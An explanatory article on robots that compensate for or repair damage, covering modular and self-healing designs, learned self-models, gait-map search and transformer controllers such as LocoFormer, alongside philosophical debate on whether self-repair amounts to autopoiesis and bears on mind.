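# Self-repairing, self-modeling and self-healing robots, and whether repair amounts to self-production

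## What counts as self-repair, and why does it bear on minds?

Self-repairing robots are machines that regain a lost ability, or restore a damaged part of their bodies, with little or no help from a technician. Engineers want them for places that people cannot easily reach, such as nuclear plants and the sea floor, where a broken leg can end a mission. Philosophers are interested in them because, according to one influential family of theories, only living things have minds, and living things are systems that continually produce themselves. A machine that mends its own body seems like a step toward self-production, though how large a step is disputed.

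In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) cut the lower legs off a four-legged robot and left it under the control of the same neural network, which had not been trained on any such body. At first the robot only stepped in place. After seven or eight seconds (tens of seconds, according to a caption in the same paper), the network settled on large swings at the thigh joints, and the robot walked on its knees.

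The robot could walk again, but on its stumps, as nothing had grown back. A robot built from detachable units might instead have dropped the stump and joined a spare lower leg to its thigh. A skin made of the right kind of rubber might have closed up again if the blade had only slit it. A leg of living muscle might have healed much as an animal's does. Robots of all these kinds exist, and people loosely call what each of them does "self-repair".

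### Four responses to damage

The robot on its knees was compensating, which means it regained a function by behaving differently while its body stayed damaged. Compensation needs no spare parts or extra energy, but it does need instruction from outside, most of it in advance. Liu and colleagues trained their controller in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots, and that variety prepared it for a body outside the training set.

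A robot may recover only poor function. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, simulated a six-legged robot that lost a whole leg, lost the outer segment of a leg, or had a leg lock rigid. Kim's program tried at most ten gaits from a stock of 24, without resetting the robot between trials, and kept the most promising. The score, from 0 to 1, compared the damaged robot's speed, straightness, economy and steadiness with those of the intact robot. On average, the chosen gait scored 0.086 higher than the old gait did after the damage, but scores stayed low when the robot had lost a whole leg or an outer segment.

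Some robots compensate with the help of a self-model, an internal description of the robot's own body that predicts what will happen when the motors move. The robot learns or revises this description from its own data. The self-model of a robot with four intact legs might predict that the trunk will tilt by a certain angle when one knee bends. If the measured tilt differs, the body may have changed. The robot can then revise the model to fit the new readings and use it to work out a new gait, as one four-legged robot did in 2006 after losing part of a leg. LocoFormer has no such self-model. Its network develops distinct patterns of activity for different bodies within about five seconds, and Liu and colleagues call these internal models, but the network outputs target joint positions, not predictions about the body.

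Replacing a robot's parts restores both its structure and its function. These parts are usually modules, standard units that can join with and separate from others like them. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) divides the process into detecting the failed module, ejecting it and installing a working one. According to the survey, this requires that the robot be able to alter itself and that new parts be available.

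Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, demonstrated the last two of those steps with bar-shaped modules that lengthen, shorten and connect by magnets at their tips. Six bars formed a pyramid, which used a seventh as a walking stick. In a test of what happens when the seventh bar runs out of power, the robot attached itself to a loose bar nearby, let the dead one drop and roll down a slope, tipped itself over twice, and swung the new bar into place. It was walking again after about six minutes. But somebody had made the spare bar, charged it and left it within reach, and a human operator controlled the robot from a keyboard.

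Other experiments by the same team show why repair needs a standard. Wyder and colleagues let a triangle of three bars crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge, so that the impact might break its joints, and then tried to put it back together. In one attempt the rear bar came loose at both ends, rolled, and stuck to the point where the other two met. The bars had rejoined, but the attempt counted as a failure because they formed a three-pointed star instead of a triangle. The target form of a repair process is the shape or state it restores. Here the experimenters chose the target form. In other systems it may be stored in a program, or in no particular place, as when a material settles into its most stable state.

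Self-healing materials come close to that last description. After a cut, their broken bonds or conductive paths re-form when the two faces are pressed together, in some materials at room temperature and in others only with heat. This restores the material's continuity and some or all of its strength or conductivity. The original shape returns only if the faces are aligned correctly, and missing pieces are not replaced. The bonds re-form without instructions, but someone or something may have to bring the faces together and heat them.

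Some robots consist partly or wholly of living cells. A biohybrid robot combines cells or tissue with an artificial structure (muscle on a flexible skeleton, for example), while xenobots are tiny machines built from frog cells alone. Living tissue can close a wound, which restores substance and often shape. The cells need nourishment and suitable surroundings to do this, but they can make the new proteins and membranes themselves. The robot's builders arrange the tissue but do not have to program the healing, because the cells inherit the machinery for it.

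In the strict sense, self-repair means that a system restores its damaged structure by its own operation, so compensation doesn't count. A dog that limps has adapted to its injury, but limping doesn't mend the leg. Some other cases are doubtful because the system relies on outside help. The pyramid robot's motors and magnets did the lifting, but a person made the decisions. A polymer that heals only in an oven needs someone to heat it.

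### Mending and making

Self-repair once seemed to separate organisms from machines. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, recall that the biologist Jakob von Uexküll thought organisms, unlike machines, could repair themselves because they also constitute themselves. Someone makes a pocket watch by adding finished hands, springs and cogs to a common centrepiece, he argued, while a newt develops its organs outward from a single cell. Robots can now repair themselves, but the comparison with the watch still fits the pyramid robot rather well, since it repairs itself by adding a finished part.

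The Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela turned this kind of contrast into a definition in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980). They define an autopoietic, or self-making, system as a network of processes that produce components. These components keep regenerating the network through their interactions, and they make it a distinct unit in space. The standard example is a living cell. As Froese and Ziemke explain, the cell's metabolism constructs both itself and the membrane around it, and the membrane keeps the metabolism from diffusing into the surroundings.

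Allopoietic machines, by contrast, produce something other than themselves. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) gives the example of a car factory, which makes cars and not more factories. Maturana and Varela use the car itself. Many processes go on in a running car, but none of them produces pistons or doors, which are made by other processes elsewhere. A car with self-sealing tyres would still be allopoietic, because sealing a tyre does not produce one.

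None of this rules robots out from the start. Maturana and Varela regard living things as a special kind of machine and hold that many different sorts of component could realise the same organisation. They also dismiss as "nonsense" the fear that life would lose its wonder if people could design it. So the fact that a human built something does not settle whether it is autopoietic. Froese and Ziemke, however, hold that life cannot simply be built from outside, as a robot is, and has to generate itself under the right conditions.

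The definition also does not require self-sufficiency. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, stresses that an organism keeps its organisation only through a constant flux of matter, so it must be an open system. A robot's need for a power socket therefore counts against it no more than a dog's need for food does. The definition depends instead on whether a system makes its components from material it takes in, or takes in components that somebody else has made.

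### From self-production to mind

Life-mind continuity is the thesis that mind shares its basic organisation with life. Thompson explains its appeal with the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sucrose is food only in relation to the bacterium's metabolism, although it is a molecule regardless of what the bacterium does. Because the bacterium has to keep producing itself, some things in its surroundings are good for it and others bad, and it acts accordingly. Thompson calls this sense-making and counts it as a minimal form of cognition.

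The claim that life and mind are continuous can mean two things. The first is that life is necessary for mind, so whatever has a mind is alive, though some living things may have no mind. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called this weak continuity, and Oest (2024) examines his formulation in *Life-mind continuity*. The second is that life is sufficient for mind, so every living thing has one. Kirchhoff and Froese (2017) defend both claims in *Where There is Life There is Mind*, for a basic kind of mind that has no beliefs or other meaningful contents. Oest warns that neither claim follows from a shared pattern of organisation alone. Life and mind might share many features that are still not enough to make a thing alive.

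Whether life is necessary or only sufficient for mind affects what we can conclude about robots. Suppose that to be alive is to be autopoietic, or self-producing, as Maturana and Varela hold. If life is necessary for mind, a robot that does not produce itself has no mind, however well it repairs itself, and a robot that did produce itself might still lack one. If life is only sufficient, a self-producing robot would have a mind, but an ordinary robot's failure to produce itself would not show that it lacks one.

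A separate dispute is about how self-production relates to cognition. Froese and Ziemke discuss an argument by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart that autopoiesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. On Bourgine and Stewart's definition, a system is cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that keep it within some limit. A robot that roams a tabletop without stopping or falling off would qualify, although it produces no part of itself. Bourgine and Stewart also describe mathematically a simple chemical system that produces itself but does nothing one could call sensing or acting. Froese and Ziemke reply that the experimenter sets the robot's limit. If the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table, it stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle, though crossing makes no difference to the robot. This reply works well for a line drawn on the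 table but is less obviously right about the edge, since a fall can break the robot. A robot that detected and repaired the damage would be an even harder case for the reply.

"Mind" can also mean either cognition or conscious experience. In 2004 Thompson took a bacterium's sense-making to be cognition but not necessarily consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes to Thompson the stronger view that self-production implies consciousness, and Oest notes that Thompson later changed position on sentience. An argument that a robot has cognition may therefore not show that it is conscious.

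*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, argues that even if an AI system could anticipate events as organisms do, it would not thereby be alive or a candidate for consciousness, because outside agents would still have to build and maintain its predictive machinery. Robots that repair themselves challenge the claim about maintenance. They do much less to challenge the claim about building, as long as their modules, motors and polymers are made in factories. This leaves open whether a robot that repairs itself also produces itself, and whether self-production matters for having a mind.

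## How can a robot find out that its body has changed?

A robot that loses part of a leg rarely has a sensor that reports the loss. The motors above the break still turn, and the joints still reach the angles that the controller commands. The damage shows only in the results, such as the trunk tipping further than before or the gripper arriving in the wrong place. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) points out the difficulty that a robot has to measure the change with sensors mounted on the same body that has changed.

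A robot can tell that something has changed when a prediction fails. It needs more evidence to find out what changed, because a short leg, a loose joint and a patch of soft ground may all tilt the trunk by the same amount.

### Choosing the most informative movement

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University presented a four-legged robot that could tell such explanations apart with very few movements. It had eight motorised joints, an angle sensor on each joint, and two sensors for the tilt of its trunk. The angle sensors only confirmed that each motor had moved its joint as commanded, so all the evidence about the body's shape came from the tilt sensors.

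The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its trunk tilted. A program then built 15 candidate self-models, each a small physical simulation of a possible body. It varied these at random and kept the variants that best reproduced the recorded tilt. It then searched in simulation for a movement that would make the 15 candidates' predicted tilts differ as much as possible. The robot performed that movement, and the program refitted the candidates to all the readings so far. After 16 rounds, the program used the most accurate model to search for a sequence of movements that would carry the simulated body forward. The robot then made its first attempt to walk.

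The simulation was meant to reduce the number of physical trials. Earlier robots had recovered from damage by physical trial and error, without a self-model, but this could take hundreds or thousands of attempts. Bongard explained in Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured* that a planetary rover that tries so many movements may damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

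A made-up example shows why disagreement is a good guide. Suppose that the robot has three candidate bodies, which differ only in the state of the right front leg, and can choose between two movements. Each candidate predicts a tilt for each movement:

| Candidate body | Lean away from the leg | Lean onto the leg |
|---|---|---|
| Leg whole | 20° | 2° |
| Half the lower leg missing | 21° | 8° |
| Whole lower leg missing | 22° | 14° |
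| Variance of the predictions | 0.67 | 24 |

Suppose also that the tilt sensor is accurate to within 2° and that the whole lower leg is missing. If the robot leans away from the leg, the sensor might read 21°, which fits all three candidates. If it leans onto the leg, the sensor might read 13°, which is 11° from the first prediction, 5° from the second and 1° from the third, so only the third candidate fits. The robot learns almost nothing from leaning away, even though that produces the bigger tilt, because the tilt is nearly the same whichever candidate is right. The robot can calculate the variances before it moves, without knowing which body it has.

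Bongard and his colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. In one, the robot made 16 random movements and the program did all its modelling afterwards. In the other, modelling alternated with movement, as in the full method, but the movements were random. They ran each version 30 times, with about 250,000 simulations per run. The full method found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 runs, compared with 7 when modelling came last and 8 when it alternated with random movements. Alternating modelling with movement therefore made little difference by itself, and any advantage came from the choice of movements. With only 30 runs of each version, though, a gap of this size could plausibly be due to chance.

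The results after damage are more convincing. The researchers removed the lower part of one leg, which left it 9.7 centimetres long, and ran each version another 30 times. The full method's estimates of the remaining length were off by 2.17 centimetres on average, compared with 5.60 and 4.55 centimetres for the other two versions, whose errors also varied far more from run to run.

Even the full method got the intact body wrong more often than not, and a robot has no independent view of its body to catch the mistake. It can, however, measure how much its candidate models still disagree. Across the 30 runs with the intact robot, those that ended in more disagreement tended to have less accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.425. Agreement is therefore a useful but unreliable sign of accuracy. The researchers chose the model from the run whose candidates agreed best, and it did have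 the right layout. They used this model to plan the robot's gaits and as the starting point for every run after the damage. The results after damage therefore show how well the robot could revise a good self-model, but not how well it would have done with a typical one.

The robot could walk using the chosen model. The program used the model to plan 30 gaits, which clearly tended to move the real robot forward, unlike 30 random behaviours, though the distances differed from the predictions. According to Scientific American, the intact robot threw itself forward rather like an inchworm, and it hobbled after losing part of a leg. The process was slow because the researchers allowed 20 minutes between test movements.

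The robot also started with some knowledge of its body. The researchers gave it the number of limbs and restricted the candidate models to flat arrangements of those limbs, in chains or branching trees. After the damage, they let the program change only the sizes of the limbs in the layout it had already inferred. It could therefore model a leg that had become shorter, but it could not have modeled a leg that had come off and stuck on somewhere else. In that case, the candidates might come to agree with one another and all be wrong.

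### Learning a self-model from data

Bongard and his colleagues considered using neural networks for their self-models but decided against it. A person can look at a simulated body and see whether the legs are in the right places, which is hard to do with a network. A network that predicts only tilt also can't be used to judge how far a gait will carry the robot. Lipson's later group at Columbia University did use networks, because a network can learn a body's behaviour from examples without a list of possible limbs and joints.

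In *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, the university's own account, Evarts (2019) describes an early result by Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson. A four-jointed arm moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training on this data, a network's predictions matched the physical arm to within about four centimetres. The arm could then pick up objects and drop them in a container. It succeeded every time if it could recalibrate its position between steps, but only 44% of the time without any feedback during the task. To imitate damage, the researchers replaced one part with a deformed, 3D-printed one. The robot detected the change, gathered new data by moving at random, retrained the network and resumed its tasks with little loss of performance.

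Learning a self-model may be most worthwhile for robots with complicated bodies. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared robots that learned a self-model with robots that learned their task directly in *On the origins of self-modeling*. The advantage of a self-model grew with the number of independent movements a robot could make, and the relation was close (R² = 0.90).

Many learned self-models predict only what their designers chose to track, such as the position of the gripper. Such a model does little to keep the elbow from hitting a shelf. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to represent a whole arm. Five depth cameras scanned the arm in 7,888 random poses while the robot recorded its joint angles. Given a set of joint angles and any point in space, the network estimates how far that point is from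 the arm's surface. A distance of zero means the point is on the surface, so the robot can map its whole body in a pose it has never taken by checking many points. In simulation, the robot used the model to plan 95 routes around an obstacle, and 92 were free of collisions.

The first sign of damage to this arm is a jump in the model's error, when the scanned body no longer fits the predicted one. To find the cause, Chen and colleagues use the model to search for the joint angles that would best explain the scan, then compare them with the angles the robot commanded. In one test they unplugged a motor, which left its joint stuck at 90°. The search returned about 90° for that joint whatever the command, so the motor had to be at fault. In another test they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The inferred angles matched the commands but the shape did not fit, which meant the body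 itself had changed. With 50 new scans and about eight minutes of training, the model fitted the altered arm again.

This diagnosis works by elimination, and the researchers considered only two possible faults, a broken motor or a changed shape. They left cases with both faults to later work. The diagnosis therefore still needed a list of possible faults, even though the network had removed the need for a list of possible bodies.

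Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, needed only a single ordinary camera. Their robot, also a four-jointed arm, learns to predict its own silhouette. For each pixel, the network takes 64 points along the camera's line of sight and estimates how likely each point is to be part of the arm and whether the camera could see it there. It multiplies the two numbers for each point and adds up the products. These sums form the predicted silhouette, and training reduces the squared difference between it and the real one. At first the network tended to predict a completely black image, which is nearly right because the arm fills so little of the picture. The researchers restarted training when this happened and focused training on the middle of the image for the first 200 rounds.

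When Hu and colleagues replaced a straight link in the robot's arm with a bent one, the camera image stopped matching the model's prediction. They retrained the model on sets of 10 to 10,000 new images, and its predictions shifted to fit the bent arm.

The method makes some prior assumptions about how the robot moves, although the researchers say in their abstract that it does away with them. A fixed camera sees the arm from only one side, so the researchers used the two joints at the base to turn the arm in front of it, which gives the same views as moving a camera around the arm. This required them to write the rotation of those two joints into the model. They also supplied the camera's position, painted the arm black and blue, and put it in front of a plain background.

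These three robots moved at random or worked through a grid of poses, rather than choosing their movements by disagreement. They collected thousands of examples, while the 2006 robot needed only 16 movements. It needed so few because its designers had built the physics and much of the anatomy into the simulation, whereas a network has to learn these from data. Most of that data is collected before the damage, as Chen and colleagues' 50 scans show, but a robot that breaks early in its working life may not have finished collecting it.

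Other learned self-models differ in what the camera sees or in what the network predicts. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a robot with 12 motorised joints that learns how it moves using only the view from a camera on its body. The system in MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* learns a robot's shape and how each point on its body will move in response to a motor command. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reports detailed images of arms in new poses, but worse results when the joints move through a wider range. Columbia Engineering reports that Lipson has called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", but the experiments test only how well the models predict and guide movement.

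An outside camera may also show other moving things, which the robot must distinguish from itself. Nguyen and colleagues describe a humanoid that identifies its own body among several in view by finding the one that moves when the robot issues a command. It can then build a three-dimensional model of that body.

### When the picture is bad

Plain backgrounds and clean images are easy to arrange in a laboratory. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, tested what happens without them, using Hu and colleagues' data and a similar arm of their own. Blur, scattered black and white pixels, and general graininess each raised the model's error three- to fivefold. With errors that large, a trained self-model is probably less accurate than no model. The self-model's error is about 0.006 on cleaned-up images and would be about 0.018 if it tripled, while a robot that looked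 up the stored image with the most similar joint angles had an error of 0.010.

An earlier stage of the method, which separates the arm from its background by colour, failed when the researchers put leaves, pigeons or ordinary laboratory equipment behind the arm. They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the true outline by the total area the two covered. A perfect match scores 1, and the colour method scored between 0.15 and 0.25.

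A robot that treats a gap between the predicted and the observed image as a sign of damage could mistake a smeared lens for a bent link. It might then retrain on the bad images and spoil a correct self-model.

Rezvani and colleagues largely fixed the problem. They trained a second network to pick out the arm, which raised the outline scores to about 0.7, and they applied a different filter to each kind of noise, which brought the error back close to its original level. But they had added the noise themselves, so they knew which filter to use. A robot in a dusty mine would first have to identify what was degrading its images.

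### Finding a missing leg without a camera

A walking robot can avoid these problems by relying on its sense of balance, as the robot of 2006 did. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025) used one cheap motion sensor on the trunk of a six-legged robot. A healthy robot's trunk rocks by less than 5° within any half-second. If the rocking exceeds that for two seconds, the program reports damage.

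To find out which leg is at fault, the program describes the body as a string of 18 ones and zeros, one for each of the three links in each leg. A zero means the link is missing. Nothing can hang from a missing link, so each leg has only four possible states, and there are 4,096 possible bodies. The program starts with ten of them, simulates five seconds of walking in each, and adds up the differences between the simulated and measured angles of the trunk. It keeps the better half, replaces the rest with mixtures and random variations, and repeats this for 20 generations. Before comparing the angles, it filters out rapid vibration and aligns the two recordings in time, because the sensor's noise and delays could otherwise make a wrong body look like the best match.

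The program identified the damaged legs in 16 of 18 tests, taking between nine and ten minutes each time, and also succeeded in a trial on a slope covered with sand and rocks. Of the 18 tests, it was right in all 14 with two damaged legs, but in only two of the four with one. When only leg 3 was damaged, for example, it reported damage to leg 2 as well. The robot walks by moving its legs in two groups of three, and legs 2 and 3 belong to the same group. Losing either or both makes the trunk lurch in much the same way.

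The count of correct answers also overstates the program's accuracy, since the program often named the right legs but the wrong number of missing links. The researchers attributed these errors partly to having locked the links in place instead of removing them, which left the real robot carrying weight that the simulated one had lost.

A well-chosen movement could settle the confusion between legs 2 and 3. The robot might put its weight on each leg in turn, as in the example of the three candidate bodies. Farghdani and colleagues used only the robot's normal walk, because special test movements might make the damage worse. The movement that reveals most about a weak leg often puts weight on it, and a robot on a slope may not survive that. The 2006 program ranked movements by how informative they were and ignored risk. A better program would weigh information against risk, and Farghdani and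 colleagues name better diagnostic movements as a subject for future research.

### Adapting in seconds

Ten minutes is a long delay for a robot in the middle of a task. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the delay to 37 seconds for a single soft actuator, the part that produces movement. Each actuator is a plastic cylinder cut into a lattice, which lengthens or shortens when a motor twists it. Engineers call such a lattice an architected material because its behaviour depends on its geometry as well as on the plastic. The self-model uses a cylinder's deformation to estimate how hard the cylinder is pushing and twisting, which lets the robot sense what it touches.

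Damage to the lattice is easy to describe because a cut anywhere along a strut has the same effect. The researchers could therefore list 54 distinct cuts and melted patches and treat any damaged cylinder as a combination of up to three. They recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged cylinders, then trained one network to compress each combination into three numbers and another to predict forces from those numbers and the cylinder's shape. They picked 30 of the compressed descriptions that differ widely from one another.

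After an injury, the robot collects 30 seconds of data and has all 30 versions of the model predict the forces. Without any further training, it then finds the weighted sum of their predictions that comes closest to the measured forces, a standard calculation that takes about two seconds. For single cuts, this reduced the error by 87% on average.

Avtges and colleagues also built a soft wrist from six of these cylinders and had a robot arm slide it along a curved surface by touch alone. The intact wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one cylinder and cut another, the wrist lost contact with the surface and could not finish. Once the model had adapted, the wrist again stayed in contact for 85% of the path.

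The speed depends on preparation, since the researchers had to damage dozens of cylinders beforehand. While it adapts, the robot also needs a reliable measurement of force, either from a separate sensor or from lifting a known weight. A weighted sum of 30 imaginary injuries can predict forces well without revealing which strut has broken. That is enough for a robot that only has to keep working, but to replace the broken part, a robot would still have to find it.

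The same experiments show that repair also changes a body. The researchers cut five cylinders and glued them back together. Every strut was whole again, but the cylinders' stiffness had changed by between 6% and 12%, with three stiffer than when they were new and two softer. The program handles a glued joint the same way it handles a cut, by fitting the weights again. A robot that repairs itself may therefore have to relearn its body after both the injury and the repair.

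## Can a damaged robot recover without a model of its body?

A dog that loses a leg learns to limp without working out which bones are gone. A robot that only has to keep walking might also skip the diagnosis and try different gaits until one works, but there are too many gaits to try them all. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes each gait of a six-legged robot with 36 numbers, each with 21 possible values. Its method, intelligent trial and error, does most of the searching in simulation before the robot is damaged.

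### A map of gaits

The first stage fills a map with gaits that use the legs in different ways. A gait's place on the map depends on the percentage of time each of the six legs touches the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and each cell holds only the fastest gait of its type found so far.

The program starts with 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly picks a gait from the map, randomly alters some of its 36 numbers and simulates the result. The altered gait may use the legs differently and so belong in another cell. The program stores it in its cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower gait. After 40 million rounds, or about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

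An intact robot doesn't need most of these gaits because it can walk with the fastest one. The others become useful after a leg is damaged, because some of them barely use that leg. The method assumes that such gaits work about as well on the damaged robot as on the intact one.

The map does come from a model of the body, because the simulator contains a copy of the intact robot. After an injury, the robot revises its estimates of how fast each gait will go, but never the model itself.

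### Searching the map

The second stage begins when the robot's performance drops by more than a set amount. The robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed for five seconds and measures its progress with a depth camera. A Gaussian process then applies the result to similar gaits. This is a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from a few measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. The new prediction for a gait *x* is

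μ(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**m** − **s**)

Here *P*(*x*) is the speed stored in the map for gait *x*. The list **m** holds the measured speeds of the gaits tried so far and **s** their simulated speeds, so **m** − **s** is the map's error for each one. The list **k** gives the similarity between *x* and each gait tried, from 1 for identical leg use to almost 0 for very different leg use. The table **K** gives the similarities among the tried gaits, plus a small allowance for noise, and its inverse keeps two nearly identical trials from counting twice. This search starts with the map's speed for each gait, whereas an ordinary search of this kind starts with the same guess for all of them. A gait unlike any the robot has tried therefore keeps its simulated speed.

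Suppose a robot has lost its left middle leg, and the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for gait A, 0.30 for gait B and 0.25 for gait C. Gaits A and B both rely on the missing leg and have a similarity of 0.8. Gait C hardly uses that leg, and its similarity to A is 0.05. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.04 metres per second, which is 0.28 less than predicted. The prediction for B drops by 0.8 × 0.28, to about 0.08, while the prediction for C drops only to about 0.24. The robot therefore tries C next instead of B.

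The program adds a small bonus for uncertainty to each gait's predicted speed and tries the gait with the highest total. It stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. If C reaches 0.22 in the example, no other prediction is higher, and the search ends. When trials are slower than predicted, the program lowers its predictions, which also lowers the speed required to stop, so the search can end at a speed the damaged body can reach. Cully and colleagues also capped the search at 20 trials, but only 2 of 240 experiments reached the cap.

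They ran 40 experiments on the physical robot in each of six conditions and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds after the search are medians:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait after search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
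| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds. The slowest 5% of runs took more than 134 seconds, slightly longer than the two minutes given in the paper's abstract. The new gaits were three to seven times as fast as the hand-designed one, but that gait had almost stopped working. The damaged robots reached 53% to 75% of the speed of the intact robot's best gait.

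A robot can't recover this way if the map contains nothing suitable. Cully and colleagues also tested an eight-jointed arm with 14 combinations of stuck and misaligned joints. The arm got within five centimetres of its target in every run for 12 combinations, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two, because the map didn't include the postures it needed.

### Other ways to search

The map can also come from a real robot instead of a simulator. The system in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) learned a set of skills on a four-legged robot and then applied the same search to them. After damage to its back left leg, the robot recovered within eight trials. In simulation, the approach worked well when an upper-leg joint failed, but a rival method that kept its skills close to the best known skill did better when a whole leg failed.

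A robot may even be able to recover without a map. In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) simulated soft robots made of up to 25 square blocks and disabled a fifth of the blocks that produce movement. The program could change only the timing of the remaining ones. It tried three random variations on the old gait, used a Gaussian process to choose six more trials, and kept the best gait it had found, or the old one if none was better. In a final test, Zhang tried two damage patterns on each of 75 new bodies, and 69 of them improved under both. Among the bodies that had lost performance, the program recovered 66% of the total loss, though the median body recovered only 42% of its loss.

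Cully and colleagues had found that a Gaussian-process search without a map produced no working gait for their six-legged robot. The results may differ because Zhang's robots moved in a two-dimensional world and began with a gait that often still partly worked. The benchmark also reset the robot to its starting state before every trial.

A robot in a collapsed building can't start over from the same place after each attempt. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, therefore combined a gait map with a planner. After each three-second movement, their program updates its predictions of where every gait on the map will take the damaged robot. It then plans a route to the target around any obstacles, and the robot makes only the first movement of the plan. The robot learns while doing its job, and after a bad movement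 it loses some time but no one has to carry it back.

In simulation, a six-legged robot with one or two damaged legs regained 52% to 80% of its ability, judged by how many movements it needed to reach each target. A physical robot without its right middle leg needed a median of 13 movements per target in one arena and 18 in another. Without learning, the same planner needed 28 and 25. The program had the obstacles' locations, and an external motion-capture system tracked the robot.

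Searching for a new gait may not improve a robot's overall performance when the old one still works fairly well. In Kim's simulations, also without resets, a robot with a locked leg ended up with a better gait than its old one. But it spent so much time on poor trials that its average score over the whole recovery was no better than if it had kept the old gait, and possibly worse.

### Adapting without a search

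LocoFormer, the network that learned to walk on its knees, computes each command from a long record of what the robot has recently sensed and done, rather than trying out a list of gaits. It is a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, which computes each output by weighing the relevant earlier inputs. Most walking controllers use a record of a few hundred milliseconds. Liu and colleagues calculate that a six-layer version of LocoFormer can use up to 896 time steps, or about 18 seconds. The strengths of the network's connections stay fixed after training, so all the adaptation comes from this record.

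The network learned to do this through trial and error in simulation. The training bodies had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and varied widely in their joints, masses, motor responses and limits of movement. In each training episode, the network controlled one of these bodies without being given a description of it. It often had some time to experiment, during which it could fall and start again. Its memory carried over from one attempt to the next, and its score covered the whole episode, so it scored higher if it used its first movements, including its falls, to improve the later ones.

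Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot by having software hold the joint at a fixed angle. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs, and was walking again after two to three seconds, although none of the training robots had three legs. The cut to the lower legs was a bigger change, and adapting to it took longer. *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), a post by Skild AI, where Liu and colleagues work, adds that the robot flipped over after the same cut when it used a controller trained for that one robot.

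In another test, the network had to balance a four-legged robot on its hind legs, which have no ankle motors. The robot fell on the first attempt but walked stably on the third.

These demonstrations show that the network can adapt to such damage, but they don't include success rates. Training the network took about 500 times as much computing as training a controller for a single robot.

### Does it help to estimate the body?

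LocoFormer adapts implicitly, because its network goes straight from its record of movements to its next command. Other controllers first estimate what has changed. This estimate can be explicit, made up of named quantities such as the range of a knee or the mass of the trunk, or latent, a short list of useful numbers that a network has learned to compute and that need not correspond to any named quantity. For example, the controller in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) infers a latent estimate from a 68-kilogram robot's recent movements, which helps the robot keep walking when a motor loses power. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that learned representations can cover effects that are hard to model, such as soft ground, while explicit methods provide named physical estimates.

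Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, compared all three approaches on a simulated four-legged robot. They trained one network to walk when given the robot's joint ranges and trunk mass, and another to estimate these from the last 20 time steps, or 0.4 seconds. After a sudden change, the estimates settled on the right values within about 0.4 seconds. With either explicit or latent estimates, the robot walked nearly as well as with the true values. It generally did worse with the implicit controller.

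This result does not show that LocoFormer would do better with an explicit estimate. Li and colleagues present their implicit controller as an example of the same approach, but by their definition it received only the short history. In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, knowing the body's layout evidently did not make up for a short memory. They gave a similar network an accurate description of each robot's joints and limbs but a memory of only 64 time steps. On ten unfamiliar, undamaged robots, it covered 78% of the distance to a goal on average, while LocoFormer covered 96% with no description.

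Li and colleagues also tested a physical robot, but they compared the explicit estimate only against no adaptation, with ten trials per condition. When they restricted the front right leg to 30% of its normal range, adaptation raised the success rate from 20% to 80%, and the robot used the stiff leg as a crutch. At 10% of the range, the rate rose from zero to 30%. With a five-kilogram load, it rose from zero to 50%. These results show that adaptation helps, but they don't show that explicit estimates are the best way to adapt.

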